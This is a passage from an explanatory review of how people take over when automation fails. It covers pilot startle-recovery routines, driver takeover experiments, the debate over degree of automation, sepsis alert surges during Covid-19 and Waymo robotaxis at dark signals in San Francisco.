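| Who or what discovered the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alarm; 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% system malfunction; 24% wrong manual input; 21% too much trust; 19% lack of knowledge; 14% poor awareness |

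De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fitted the sensemaking explanation on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests.

The pilots' answers about causes do not clearly favour either explanation. De Boer and Dekker reported too much trust and poor awareness as 12 and 8 per cent of the 315 reasons that the pilots ticked, but malfunctions as 63 per cent of the 180 surprises. As shares of surprises, too much trust and poor awareness become 21 and 14 per cent, as in the table. Too much trust was then about as common as lack of knowledge, assuming that the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises.

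The conclusion about causes therefore depends on how we interpret the answers of pilots who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as misunderstandings of the automation, because certified aircraft systems rarely break down. Many probably were, but the pilots could have ticked "lack of knowledge" and often did not. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check their answers against maintenance records.

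The question about discovery is also a poor test, because the survey asked for a moment when the pilot had exclaimed in surprise and so mostly collected events that the pilot had noticed. A pilot who trusted the automation so much that they missed its mistake would have had nothing to report. A pilot who has had several surprises a year for a decade has probably adjusted to them already, so one more might do little to change their trust under either explanation.

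De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common with complex autopilot modes and among less experienced pilots, which suggests gaps in knowledge. Surprises were also more common during duty periods of over eight hours, when tired pilots might well have lapses of attention. Each explanation is probably right about some surprises. A typical survey respondent had 7,500 hours of experience, which makes it hard to argue that surprise is a sign of an unusually careless pilot.

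### What incident reports leave out

American pilots and other aviation workers can send voluntary, confidential accounts of things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Rivera and colleagues searched it for reports from airline and commuter flights between 1994 and 2013. They found 902 reports in which flight crew described being surprised, but only 134 in which they used a form of the word "startle".

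Only 49 of those 134 reports described a real startle, with an intense stimulus such as a balloon passing close to the nose. In the other 85, the pilots seem to have meant surprise. One pilot reported being startled when the captain reduced power and turned back to Atlanta without saying anything. None of the 49 startles led to a loss of control or a similar outcome.

A follow-up by Talone, Rivera and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, counted how often those three words appeared in the same NASA database and in American accident records. Distraction appeared most often in both, followed by surprise and then startle. The accident records contained 56 mentions of distraction, 26 of surprise and 4 of startle. But these are counts of words, and some of the reports concerned air traffic controllers or cabin crew.

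Voluntary reports capture only a tiny share of surprises. If each had three automation surprises a year, the 200 Dutch pilots alone would have about 600 annually, while Rivera and colleagues found 902 reports of surprise of any kind from American airlines and commuter operators in twenty years. Pilots have little reason to fill in a form about a surprise that lasted a second, and crews who die cannot file one. A startled pilot may also not remember flinching, or may write "froze" or "stunned" instead of "startled".

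Accident reviews have the opposite problem, because they start from flights that ended badly. According to Masson, surprise made the outcome worse in over 70 per cent of the accidents that researchers reviewed for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). This does not mean that surprises usually end badly. Investigators also have more reason to look for surprise when they know that an aircraft crashed.

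A much larger study seems at first to contradict the finding that startle did no harm. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 NASA reports from 2012 to 2022 by keyword and flagged 2,642. Pilots lost control of the aircraft in 7.1 per cent of the flagged reports and 3.0 per cent of the others. NASA's analysts had also listed workload (20.0 per cent against 13.5) and fatigue (4.2 per cent against 2.3) as factors more often in the flagged reports.

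But the keywords included "disoriented", "overwhelmed" and "panic". A pilot who loses control of an aircraft for any reason is likely to use such words, so the association does not show that startle or surprise caused the loss of control. Sharma and Ganuthula rule out conclusions about cause. However, the absence of bad outcomes among 49 startles offers little reassurance. If pilots lost control in 3 per cent of reports, 49 reports would contain one or two cases on average, and could easily contain none.

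### Routines for recovering from startle and surprise

European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in training. Training cannot remove the startle reflex, so several groups have developed short routines to help pilots recover from its effects. The emergency decision-making methods that airlines already taught begin with diagnosing the problem, which is the step that stress and surprise make hardest, so the new routines begin with something simpler.

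| Routine | Steps |
|---|---|
| Unload, Roll, Power | **Unload:** breathe, relax the muscles, make firm contact with the seat, and check that both pilots are working together. **Roll:** say aloud what you see, hear and feel. **Power:** look ahead, question your assumptions, and adjust if necessary. |
| COOL | **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how hard you are pushing or pulling. **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing. **Outline:** form a diagnosis, or at least describe the problem. **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out. |
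| Aviate, Breathe, Check | **Aviate:** stabilise the flight path. **Breathe:** as in "Calm down". **Check:** as in "Observe", but without having to call out the readings. |
| Reset | Announce a reset, press back into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax the shoulders and arms, and check how the other pilot is doing. |

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed Unload, Roll, Power, a method for recovering from startle, under a contract from EASA. They named it after a drill for recovering an aircraft from an upset. *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes the trial of the method. EASA published the report as NLR's opinion and did not endorse it.

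Forty KLM pilots volunteered for classroom teaching and sessions in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators. Those who used a technique for recovering from startle collected information better after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching worked better when combined with coaching in the simulator. NLR fitted the training into a normal recurrent session, but concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last.

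"Collecting information" meant calling out observations, a step the pilots had just learned, so the main result is less impressive than it sounds. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, also point out that the pilots' task was to carry out the technique properly, not to make the best decisions. The trial showed that pilots can learn the technique, but not that it helps them handle an emergency better.

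### COOL: better decisions, worse immediate responses

Landman and colleagues tested performance directly by training twelve airline pilots to use COOL and comparing them with twelve others who received the same briefing on startle and surprise but weren't taught the routine. The pilots flew alone in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. After five practice flights, they faced four problems: a wing flap that stuck on one side, cargo that slid towards the tail during take-off, a false stall warning, and a speed reading that gradually became wrong.

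The pilots who had learned COOL made significantly better decisions. When one flap stuck, for example, a good decision was to leave the flaps up or only partly extended, because selecting full flaps would have made the aircraft very hard to land. But the same pilots' immediate responses were significantly worse. The researchers judged these by actions such as stopping a roll before it became too steep, or lowering the nose when the stall warning sounded.

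Pilots sometimes began the routine at the wrong moment, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft always came first. Landman told PsyPost (*A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots*, 2020) that the pilots were "focusing too much on executing the procedure steps" instead of more pressing problems. Some also found the routine too complex.

The sliding cargo shows why the order matters. It pitched the nose up violently, and a pilot who did not push forward quickly could lose so much speed that even full forward control would no longer lower the nose. Taking a deep breath and listing instrument readings first would use up the time needed to push forward.

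The same trade-off appears in the invented takeover in the first section, where the pilot on the busy flight needed 43 seconds and had only 40. A ten-second routine would help that pilot only if it saved at least 13 seconds elsewhere, for instance by helping the pilot find the right frame faster. If the pilot levelled the wings first and gained several minutes by doing so, the ten seconds would hardly matter.

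The trial also gives little evidence of whether pilots would remember COOL without help. The pilots in it used the whole routine in 90 per cent of the test flights and at least part of it in all of them, but the researchers had asked them to use it and attached a note with the steps to the control column. *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a different method under more ordinary conditions. The researchers showed 38 airline pilots a video about the method before a recurrent training session. Only 18 per cent used it, and many thought it unsuitable both for the exercise and for real flights.

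### Aviate, Breathe, Check: simpler but unproven

The Delft researchers then designed a shorter method, Aviate, Breathe, Check (ABC), which puts flying first. In *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) taught it to 13 airline pilots and compared them with 12 others in the same stuck-flap and sliding-cargo scenarios. They found no significant effect on performance, stress or mental effort.

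They judged performance by whether the pilot avoided selecting full landing flaps. After the cargo slid, two of the 13 pilots who had learned ABC selected full flaps, compared with five of the 12 who had not. After the flap stuck, six of 11 with ABC and five of 12 without it did so. With so few pilots, the first difference could easily be due to chance, and a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The pilots who learned ABC were also more anxious by temperament, which may have hidden some of its effect.

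Piras and colleagues left two pilots with ABC out of the stuck-flap comparison because those pilots noticed the failure too late or not at all. Excluding them made sense for testing what pilots do after a surprise, but in a real takeover, pilots also have to notice the failure.

The evidence that ABC improves on COOL comes mainly from pilots' opinions and how often they used it. After the sliding cargo, pilots rated ABC 7.0 out of 10 for usefulness, while an earlier group had given COOL the equivalent of 5.2. The ratings did not differ in this way after the stuck flap. The COOL pilots had answered on a scale of 1 to 5, and Piras and colleagues do not explain how they converted the ratings. Piras also found, in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* (2022), that pilots used ABC more often than COOL after sudden upsets. This more frequent use is encouraging for a routine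 that puts flying first, but pilots using ABC have not yet shown the better decisions that pilots made with COOL.

### The reset method in airline service

In 2017, one major European airline introduced the reset method, adapted from NLR's work. Its pilots attended a briefing, experienced a lightning strike in virtual reality and completed a simulator session of three and a half hours. Under the airline's emergency procedure, pilots first protect themselves, for instance with oxygen masks, and get the flight path under control. They then do the reset and call out what they observe before deciding what has failed.

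Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of these, 217 had experienced startle or surprise in flight, and 85 of those 217 (39 per cent) had used the method. Some pilots were recalling events from before the airline introduced it, which partly explains why 56 of the 132 non-users said they had been unfamiliar with it. Excluding those 56, 53 per cent had used the method.

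Pilots who used the routine rarely did all of it. About 71 per cent checked on their colleague and 68 per cent took deep breaths, but only 40 per cent relaxed their muscles, 40 per cent pressed back into the seat and 22 per cent announced a reset. Vlaskamp and colleagues suggest dropping the seat and muscle steps.

Checking on a colleague may be popular because a stressed person can be the last to notice their own state. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed pilots before running the survey reported in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. One pilot had asked how a colleague was and only then realised how badly the event had startled him. Another crew noticed a warning light after the reset that they had missed before it.

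Of the 85 users, 71 rated the method moderately or very useful, and they reported the most improvement in stress. However, about 4 to 14 per cent reported a negative effect on particular things, such as heart rate or decision-making.

Pilots expected the method to help most after a lightning strike or a failure without a clear cause. They rated automation surprise among the situations where it would help least. One interviewee thought that in 90 per cent of automation surprises, pilots "are fully aware but just expected something else". That fits the Dutch survey, in which most surprises were harmless. But an automation failure that pilots cannot explain is also a failure without a clear cause, and they rated the method highly for those.

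### Why pilots skip the routine when they are most startled

Apart from unfamiliarity, the most common specific reason non-users gave for not using the method was that the event required urgent action (22 of 132). Another 13 had not recognised that they were startled or surprised, and nine forgot. "I acted immediately and forgot to think", one interviewee said. Some interviewees also feared that admitting to being startled would make them look incompetent, although only one non-user in the survey gave that reason.

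Pilots need the routine most when they are most startled, which is also when it is hardest to start. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox". A stressed pilot wants to act against the threat, but the routine requires them to turn away from it briefly and deal with their own reaction. Pilots are also more used to solving problems than to managing their feelings about them.

Pilots in the survey rated the method hardest to use in an upset, and 10 per cent thought it impossible there. But their answers don't support the idea that it would help most in an upset. They rated it among the least useful there, and nearly 10 per cent expected it to do harm. The idea comes from theory about stress, and nobody has measured whether it is true. Some pilots who skipped the method may have been right to fly the aircraft first.

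Practice could help pilots use the routine once the immediate danger has passed. Current simulator training may instead teach them to move on without a reset. One pilot described recovery training as "you fly the manoeuvre and continue to the next one", which leaves no pause to practise a reset. Landman told PsyPost that such a routine should be as simple as possible and that pilots should train until it becomes a natural response.

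### Perceived and measured benefit

The survey cannot show that the reset method makes flights safer. Pilots chose whether to answer, and 35 per cent of those who did were instructors, compared with about 20 per cent of the airline's pilots. Respondents judged events from memory, sometimes years later. Feeling prepared also does not necessarily mean coping better. Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2026), in *Cabin crew startle and surprise*, surveyed 348 cabin crew and found that those with startle training felt better prepared, but the training had not reduced the stress they reported during an event or their anxiety afterwards. Their training generally lacked the simple calming routines that pilots learn, so the study did not directly test the reset method.

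Some of the people who evaluated these methods had an interest in the result. NLR developed its technique under a paid contract, and contract research brought in three-quarters of its €71 million turnover in 2016. Jeroen van Rooij helped write NLR's 2018 report and co-wrote the 2025 survey with three others. He and Vlaskamp disclosed that they worked for the airline they were studying, although the survey had no funding.

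Comparing pilots who used the method with those who did not would be misleading even if they all remembered events perfectly. Pilots who had to act at once often skipped the method, so those who used it probably faced less urgent events on average, and such events are more likely to end well whether or not the pilot uses it.

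## Takeover experiments with drivers and system operators

Many more people have taken part in takeover experiments with cars than with aircraft. Most of the experiments with pilots had between 18 and 34 participants, whereas one review of driving research combined 129 studies. Driving researchers can also vary the traffic, the warning and the time available, which accident investigators can only reconstruct.

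### Bainbridge's argument

Much of this research builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, which argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator then gets less practice at controlling the process, but still needs that skill when the automation fails.

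Automation also leaves operators knowing less about the current situation. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand knows what it has been doing and roughly what it will do next. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who takes over after a sudden failure doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge also anticipated the workload problem. If a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so that person should ideally be more skilled and less busy than usual. But automation leaves them less practised, and they are busier when one event causes several failures at once. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. The paper relies on reasoning and examples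 from process control, so it does not establish how large these effects are.

### The out-of-the-loop experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, to help with it. The experiment used five levels of automation. At the lowest, people made every decision themselves. At the next three, the system offered advice, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest, the system made every decision.

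When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Full automation did the most harm, leaving people able to report the basic facts but worse at understanding what they meant. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced this harm.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the slowdown was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Fading skills are a less likely cause in a short experiment, and startle is unlikely because a navigation exercise on a computer is not frightening. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that being out of the loop can slow people down by itself, although it measured decisions and not the control of a moving vehicle.

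### How long drivers take

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, explains the two levels that matter most for takeovers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

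*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied even more. These times generally end at the driver's first response, such as steering or braking, so they leave out the time needed to stabilise the car.

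Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a task that required them to look at something else. They also took longer if the car gave only a visual request, or none, than if it used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already done one takeover in the same experiment were faster the next time, so averages over repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long a driver's first real takeover would take.

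Drivers responded faster in more urgent situations. A driver with plenty of time may finish reading a message or check the mirrors before taking the wheel, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Zhang and colleagues recommended that researchers separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. When the average is one second longer, the slowest drivers can therefore take several seconds longer.

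### Traffic, conversation and time

In *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations*, Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016) varied the demands on 72 drivers at the moment of takeover in a simulator. The drivers met traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Half were also playing Twenty Questions, which occupied their minds but left their eyes and hands free.

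When there was traffic, drivers took longer to take over, came closer to hitting other vehicles and had more collisions. The game did not affect takeover time and had only minor effects on how well they drove afterwards.

One possible reason for the difference is that drivers can stop answering questions but cannot ignore the cars around them. If so, work created by the emergency itself is more harmful than work a person can set aside, and a common cause of the emergency and the automation failure produces the more harmful kind. The comparison is imperfect because traffic also blocks escape routes, which makes the driver's problem harder even if they have just as much attention to give it.

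Drivers detect more hazards when they have more time to take over, but they still miss many. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, describe an experiment in which drivers detected 29 per cent of hazards when they had three seconds to take over and 49 per cent when they had six.

Automation can also tire drivers before they have to take over. In another study in the same review, people driving by hand reported a medium level of fatigue after 45 to 50 minutes. With automation, half the participants reached that level after 20 minutes.

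### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and then steer badly. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle safety conference, cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and as long as 40 seconds to stabilize it fully. The meta-analysis covered different conditions, so subtracting its times from these would be misleading. Still, these figures suggest that a driver can first move the wheel well before the takeover is complete.

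*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that drivers' reaction time and whether their eyes are on the road only weakly predict how well they will control the car. Other researchers tried to classify drivers' control as good or bad from physiological measurements and information about the situation. Over a three-second window, their classifications scored only 64 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

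Sun and colleagues instead built a simulated driver with three human limitations. It judges distances imprecisely, especially long ones. Its actions take effect after a delay. It also gives extra weight to objects that are approaching quickly, according to this formula:

*penalty = c × tanh(1 / estimated seconds until arrival)*

The number *c* represents how strongly the driver reacts to approaching objects, and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. The penalty is about a quarter of *c* for an obstacle four seconds away and about three quarters of *c* for an obstacle one second away.

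Even a prompt response can go wrong, because the situation may change before the correction takes effect, and the driver may overcorrect. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay.

The model continually updates its estimates of a driver's limitations based on the driver's first actions. In a study with 41 drivers, it identified more of the hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed estimates did, and identified them earlier. This supports the idea that drivers' limitations change during a takeover. However, other combinations of limitations might predict the same steering, so the result doesn't prove that these three are the right ones.

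### Silent failures

Without a takeover request, drivers have to notice a failure while the automation still appears to be working, or after it has quietly stopped.

In an experiment by Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2019), 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos. The study's title, *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving*, indicates that it concerned a change from Level 3, where drivers may look away, to Level 2, where they have to watch the road again. Some drivers might have believed that the car was still responsible for watching, so the figure is doubtful evidence of how drivers would do if they had been supervising a Level 2 car all along.

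Even in that study, leaving the lane would not prove that a driver was confused about the automation level. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who texts in a Level 2 car. The driver may wrongly think the car is at Level 3, or may know it isn't and text anyway. A clearer display of the current level would help only in the first case. A confused driver may also happen to watch the road and behave correctly. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures instead of inferring what people believe from their behaviour alone.

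Drivers who watch the road can also fail to take over. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe an experiment by Victor and colleagues that used a real car on a closed test track. The researchers explained the system's limits beforehand, and the drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car drifted into the next lane, 38 per cent did nothing. About three in ten hit a stationary object in their path.

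Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to drivers expecting the car to deal with the object. In terms of frames, these drivers could see the obstacle, but it did not conflict with their belief that the car would avoid it. When it became obvious that the car would not, they had little time left. Telling people that a system has limits does not necessarily help them recognise when it has reached one.

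Drivers did better in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), where all of them eventually responded to silent failures in a simulator. But those doing a visual non-driving-related task (NDRT) took over more slowly and left their lane more often. The proportion of drivers who fail varies greatly between studies, depending on what the car does after the failure and how soon that becomes dangerous.

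### Displays that reveal a silent failure

A car cannot warn about a hazard it has not detected, but it can continuously show what it has detected so that the driver can notice any hazard it has missed. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One display drew boxes around detected objects, another drew a green line along the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third showed both. A comparison group saw neither.

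Each driver faced six silent failures. For example, a pedestrian would step out from behind a parked vehicle, and the display would either show no box around them or draw a green line straight through them. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night.

Drivers took control in 186 of the 218 events for which Wang and colleagues report an outcome; the full design would have produced 288 events. The first visible sign of danger appeared about 10 seconds before a collision would occur, but drivers took over, on average, only 1.1 seconds before that point. This is much slower than the typical response to a takeover request, although drivers could not have known from the first sign, such as a parked vehicle, that the car would fail.

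Conditions outside the car strongly affected takeovers. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and their odds of taking over in time were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds. They had about 1.1 seconds less when the hazard was initially hidden than when it was in plain view.

The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, but Wang and colleagues concluded that the displays helped indirectly by making drivers more aware of the situation. They estimated this indirect effect by multiplying each display's effect on awareness by the effect of awareness on the tendency to take over. For the boxes, this gives 0.84 × 0.51, or about 0.43 on the model's scale. They also estimated each display's effect through other routes, and added it to the indirect effect to get the total.

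| Display | Effect through awareness | Effect by other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The total effect of displaying the planned path is practically zero. The estimates of its effects through the other routes are very uncertain, so the display may have had some benefit or done some harm. Any indirect benefit would be of little use to drivers if another effect cancelled it out.

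The indirect effect is also less certain than it looks, because drivers rated their own awareness after each event. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might well feel more aware than a driver who had hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. If it did, part of the apparent effect of awareness on success came from drivers rating their awareness higher after they had succeeded.

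The path display and the combined display clearly increased drivers' trust in the car, by about 16 and 21 points respectively, compared with an average score of 46 in the experiment. More trust is of questionable benefit when the car is about to hit someone. The boxes alone increased awareness more than the combined display did, possibly because the combination gave drivers too much to look at.

The study had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is also inconsistent about awareness at night, which is slightly lower than by day in the statistical results but higher in the discussion. The experiment tested the displays only on failures in which the car misread the road or planned a bad path, not on sudden shut-offs like the one in the 75 per cent study.

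### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The *degree of automation* is higher when machines do more of this work, particularly the later stages. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects people.

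More automation improved performance as long as it worked and, less consistently, reduced workload. When it failed, people who had worked with more automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack model, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

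Experiments have found the harm at different stages of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested thirty people at various levels of automation. Automating the execution of actions improved normal performance most but worsened recovery from failures. When the automation chose the actions, people had less workload and more awareness of the situation, the opposite of what one would expect from the lumberjack model.

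A trade-off of this kind does not make less automation the better choice. Suppose that one system leaves 10 routine errors per 1,000 hours and a more automated one leaves 4. People mishandle 5 per cent of the first system's failures and 20 per cent of the second's, and a mishandled failure does as much damage as 20 routine errors. With one failure per 1,000 hours, the damage is equivalent to 11 routine errors for the first system and 8 for the second, so more automation is safer. With three failures, it is 13 against 16, and less automation is safer. (These figures are invented.)

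Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the trade-off exists outside simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that it did not appear when licensed operators worked in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Two years earlier, they had suggested that designers might do better to abandon the concept of levels of automation. Endsley replied that the level of automation remains a key design decision.

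Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied to the power plant study. Their paper's title accepts the "absence" of the effects but denies that there was a "proper test of the lumberjack". In a proper test, the more automated system must help in normal operation, then fail in a way that leaves the operators to do what it had been doing. If the automation made little difference in normal operation, losing it should make little difference too.

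This defence is logically sound, but if the model applies only where automation clearly changes the work and then clearly fails, it is less informative about complex plants. Operators there work in teams, follow procedures and have other sources of information, and these safeguards may be why the trade-off did not appear. The laboratory evidence for the trade-off is fairly good for people working alone on tasks they have recently learned, but the size of the trade-off among trained professionals is unknown.

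### What transfers poorly

Drivers in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them. As in the pilot experiments, they may therefore feel less startled and stressed than they would on a road, but they may also take supervising less seriously. The reduced startle and stress would make real takeovers look easier than they are, while the less careful supervision would make them look harder, so adding a safety margin cannot correct for both.

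Participants also often expect a failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive included a silent failure, and the researchers told participants beforehand that they would need to intervene when the system behaved unsafely. Drivers whose automation has worked for months have much less reason to be ready.

Most drivers have never trained for takeovers, whereas pilots and plant operators rehearse failures and have procedures for many of them, so the percentage of drivers who fail is a poor predictor of how many professionals would. The direction of the effects probably transfers better. Training does not make people immune to surprise, which made experienced airline pilots miss steps in a procedure they knew.

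Driving experiments also rarely include a common cause, such as heavy rain or a confusing construction zone, that makes the automation more likely to fail and also burdens the driver. Researchers usually decide separately when the automation fails and how busy the driver is, so that they can measure each effect. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found no studies of drivers' attention that had put people on the road in bad weather for an experiment. They were surprised that researchers rarely simulated such weather either, since a simulator makes it safe.

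Finally, these takeovers are short. In the display experiment, the simulator paused as soon as the driver steered or braked firmly enough to count as taking over, whereas the crew of Qantas flight 32 still had 50 minutes of fault messages to work through after the captain had stabilised the aircraft. Drivers who do not understand what has gone wrong can also often gain time by braking, but a pilot cannot stop in mid-air and an operator may be unable to shut down a plant at once.

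## AI systems that failed in crises that also burdened their users

In takeover experiments, the event that makes the automation fail rarely also burdens the person taking over, but at least two real crises have done both. In spring 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic set off a surge of alerts from a hospital AI system while nurses were caring for unusually sick patients. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis waiting at dark traffic lights for replies from remote staff, who could not keep up. The evidence on these events comes from hospital data, company filings and city records.

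### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of Covid-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software to find patients who may be developing it. One widely used program, the Epic Sepsis Model, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, head of the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Michigan's system alerted staff when a ward patient's score reached 6.

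The first version of the model multiplied each measurement or fact about a patient by a fixed weight that the developers had estimated from earlier patients, then turned the sum into a probability. Such a model becomes less accurate if the patients change, a problem called dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

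Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain fever and heart rate have bacterial sepsis. A new virus then brings in another 100 patients with the same readings but no bacterial sepsis. The share with bacterial sepsis falls to 10 per cent, but the formula still gives all 200 patients the old score, so staff receive twice as many alerts and find the same 20 cases.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how much the alerts increased. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

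| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, but none of the rise in the total number of alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14 per cent, based on the original 953 alerts. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients who were sicker, or whose Covid-19 the model classified as sepsis.

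Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem because they had to deal with the alerts, which Singh said had reached levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. This removed the extra work at once. Doctors and nurses then had to recognise sepsis without the alerts, but they had always been responsible for the diagnosis, so they had much less to take over than a pilot does when an autopilot disconnects.

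It is less clear whether the model had become inaccurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Singh was an author of both papers. Many of the alerts could have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with Covid-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. The evidence shows that the system produced more alerts than Michigan's nurses could use, but it does not show how many were false.

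Neither paper reports whether staff missed cases of sepsis during the surge or after the pause, so the harm from the alerts and the benefit of stopping them are unknown.

Nurses can easily notice when a model sends too many alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the model overlook patients with sepsis, nurses could have discovered the failure only by finding those patients themselves. Finlayson and colleagues mention a failure of this kind by Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches but missed the swine flu epidemic. They recommend that hospitals monitor models automatically as well as collect reports from clinicians. The monitoring matters most in a crisis, when clinicians have the least time to report that a model seems wrong.

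### What has changed in sepsis prediction

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it 82 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the old version.

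With the new version, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Michigan had resumed live alerts from the old version before adopting the new one.

The comparison used data from August 2023 to March 2025, so it doesn't show how the new version would perform in a new pandemic. Training on a hospital's own records adapts the model to the patients that hospital usually treats, but cannot prepare it for a disease that does not yet appear in those records.

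### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the answer.

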